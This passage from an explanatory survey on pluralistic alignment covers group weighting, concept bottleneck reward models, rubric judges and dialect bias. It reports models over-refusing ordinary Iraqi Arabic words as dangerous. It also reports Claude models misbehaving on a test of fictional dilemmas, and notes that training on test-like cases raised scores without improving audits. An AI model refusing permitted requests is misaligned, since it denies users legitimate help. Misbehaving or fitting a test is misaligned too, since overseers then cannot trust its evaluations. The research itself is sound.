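Ignoring groups and maximizing average benefit is also a value judgment. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that this can leave a subgroup's needs unmet even when the feedback budget could have met everyone's, and proposes explicit weights for groups that deserve priority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the choice between average and worst-case benefit as an open normative question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state whose judgments define success: those of the whole population, a country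 or a subgroup. This would let readers see whose judgments a reported gain reflects, though it would not settle the disagreement over whose should count.

### Written criteria as a layer

A reward model can also base its reward on named criteria. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a concept bottleneck reward model with ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One network scores an answer on each concept, and another sets each concept's weight based on the prompt, so safety might count for more in a medical question. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

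The answer can affect the reward only through the ten scores, but the prompt also affects it through the weights. Training the two networks together encourages the leakage seen in image models.

GPT-4o labeled each concept by judging which of two answers did better on it. Because these labels cost money, Laguna and colleagues compared ways of choosing which ones to collect. Concept accuracy improved fastest when they chose the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty the most, but preference accuracy was about the same with every method. Since the study compared ways of choosing labels, it can't show whether named concepts beat an ordinary reward model. It also didn't report results by group, and it had no groups of people to compare, because the concept labels came from GPT-4o and the dataset doesn't rely on human preferences.

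The medical and general rubric systems from 2026 replace the learned weights with a fixed formula that totals the judge's marks. The formula has no term for who is asking, so it applies one standard to everyone, which suits cases where everyone should get the same thing. For such criteria to be causal, each mark would have to change when, and only when, the quality it names changes.

### Do the criteria work for every group?

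**Coverage** depends on who writes the list of concepts. The ten concepts above are broad, and none covers whether an answer respects a local custom or sounds natural in the reader's dialect. Native speakers wrote and reviewed the questions in *Mizan*, and its scoring guide for writing in Iraqi Arabic penalizes standard Arabic with a few dialect words sprinkled in, a fault that an outsider might not think to list. Human judges had not finished scoring that part when Alseelawi and Aljumaily published, so the criterion's effect is unknown.

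A criterion can also address something that matters to a group but reward the opposite of what the group wants. For example, "Reply in the user's dialect" conflicts with what the *DialectLLM* annotators said about most dialect features.

**Exclusion** requires criteria that shut out cues such as dialect, which is difficult with language models. In Yang's tests, a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state whether a problem was in African American or Standard American English at least 99% of the time. Reward models rated isolated words found only in African American English higher than those found only in standard English, but they penalized the dialect in full passages, by amounts that varied with the task and model. A judge that scores "readability" or "coherence" could apply the same penalty through those criteria. In Laguna and colleagues' design, dialect in the prompt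 could also change the weights on the criteria.

A researcher could test the judge directly by giving it the same answer in two dialects and comparing the marks on each criterion. A change in the "correctness" mark would show a fault in the judge, but a change in the "formality" mark might be accurate. The researcher would then need to consider whether formality should be a criterion.

**Equal encoding** fails when the judge reads some people's text less accurately. Suppose an answer meets all five criteria of a rubric, and the judge misses each one 5% of the time in standard English and 15% of the time in a dialect. If the misses are independent, the standard English version gets full marks 77% of the time and the dialect version 44%. A chatbot trained on these marks would learn to avoid the dialect even though no criterion mentions it. Mire and colleagues measured the 4% gap for whole judgments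 by ordinary reward models, and the studies above did not measure it for separate criteria.

The shared rule fails when groups weigh the same criteria differently. The math task of Mukherjee and colleagues illustrates this with two groups whose weights are known. Both give correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gives the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gives it to step-by-step reasoning. The table scores two invented answers, both correct. The short one gets 0.9 for brevity and 0.1 for reasoning, and the long one gets 0.1 for brevity and 0.9 for reasoning.

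| Scored by | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's weights | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Minority's weights | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| One rubric with averaged weights | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Even with every criterion judged perfectly, the rubric doesn't distinguish between the two answers, though it covers everything that either group cares about. Better criteria would not help, but separate weights for each group would if the chatbot knew which group it was answering. Named criteria make those weights easy to inspect and debate. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, some personalization methods already estimate a user's weights on common reward components from a few comparisons.

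### Teaching principles and reasons

Developers can also train a model on written principles without requiring it to work through them when it answers. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though they had been trained to give advice rather than to face dilemmas themselves. Training on stories of well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

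That last result resembles reliance on a spurious cue. A model can do well on near copies of a test by learning what the test looks like, but what it learned fails elsewhere. Training that includes reasons seems to teach the model something that applies more widely, just as a bird's feet still help identify it when the background changes.

Jack Lindsey (December 2026) was less optimistic in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if the kind of training matters as much as the amount.

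Both studies cover different situations, but neither compared users by dialect, language, education or values, so they can't show whether a principle that carries over from advice to action also carries over from standard Arabic to Iraqi Arabic. The refusals in *Mizan* are a reason for doubt, since a model that could answer every question in standard Arabic treated ordinary Iraqi words as dangerous. Alseelawi and Aljumaily did not trace the cause. An experiment could train one model on principles and another on example cases, then measure refusals and honesty on the same requests in several dialects.
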